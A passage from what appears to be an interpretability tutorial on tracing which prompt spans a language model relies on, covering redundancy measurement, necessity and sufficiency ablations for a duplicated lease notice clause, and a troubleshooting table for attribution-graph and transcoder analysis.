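$$R = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B.$$

If the fall is 0.1 for the clause, 0.2 for the table and 6.0 for both, $R$ is 5.7. The model needs one of the copies, but either is enough. $R$ can also be positive when the model uses both copies but gives the answer such a high probability that losing one copy hardly changes it. Measuring the logits as well helps to distinguish these cases.

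Searching the text will find exact copies but may miss a paraphrase, or a date from which the model can calculate the notice period. Testing every pair among 40 paragraphs would take 780 experiments. Keeping the notice clause replaced and testing the other paragraphs one at a time takes only 39. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a similar idea, conditional co-ablation, to find model components that take over when others fail. A new graph of the changed prompt may also reveal the backup source. An analyst who changes "30" to "60" should change every copy, or the lease will contradict itself.

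It helps to test whether a span is sufficient as well as whether it is necessary. *Query Circuits* (2025) runs both tests on connections inside a model by first keeping only the circuit and then removing only the circuit. For the lease, the analyst can keep the notice clause and the question and replace the other paragraphs with matched text. If the model still answers "30 days", the clause is sufficient. If the lease contains two copies of the clause, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary. Keeping randomly chosen paragraphs instead gives a baseline, which may not be zero. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, random circuits in *Query Circuits* scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness.

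### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Error nodes dominate one passage | Text unlike the transcoder's training data | Rewrite the passage in ordinary text and rebuild the graph |
| Error nodes dominate near the answer | Missing features for combining information | Try another transcoder, or swap complete MLP outputs |
| The graph finds the right span but not why the model chose it | Frozen attention | Examine the heads and feature pairs behind the attention |
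| The trace leads only to features that promote the output word | Poor target | Use a logit difference or an earlier token |
| The trace ends at generated text | The model copied its earlier output | Trace the earlier token |
| A direct edge passes the test but the output doesn't change | The patching range covers later steps, or the model compensates | End the range earlier, then compare frozen and recomputed attention |
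| Changing one token has no effect | The feature acts at many positions | Change it throughout the span |
| Random features have the same effect | The change disrupts the model in general | Use a smaller change or values from a matched prompt |
| The effect appears only with recomputed attention | The feature influences where the model attends | Trace the attention scores |
| The effect appears only with frozen attention | Another source takes over | Replace the suspected copies together |
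| Only the first changed answer token becomes less likely | Later tokens depend on the original answer | Regenerate the answer |
| The log-probability falls but new answers mean the same | The change affects wording, or is too small to change the answer | Compare the probabilities of answers with different meanings |
| Cross-layer and per-layer graphs disagree | One transcoder skips or invents a step | Test the disputed features in the original model |
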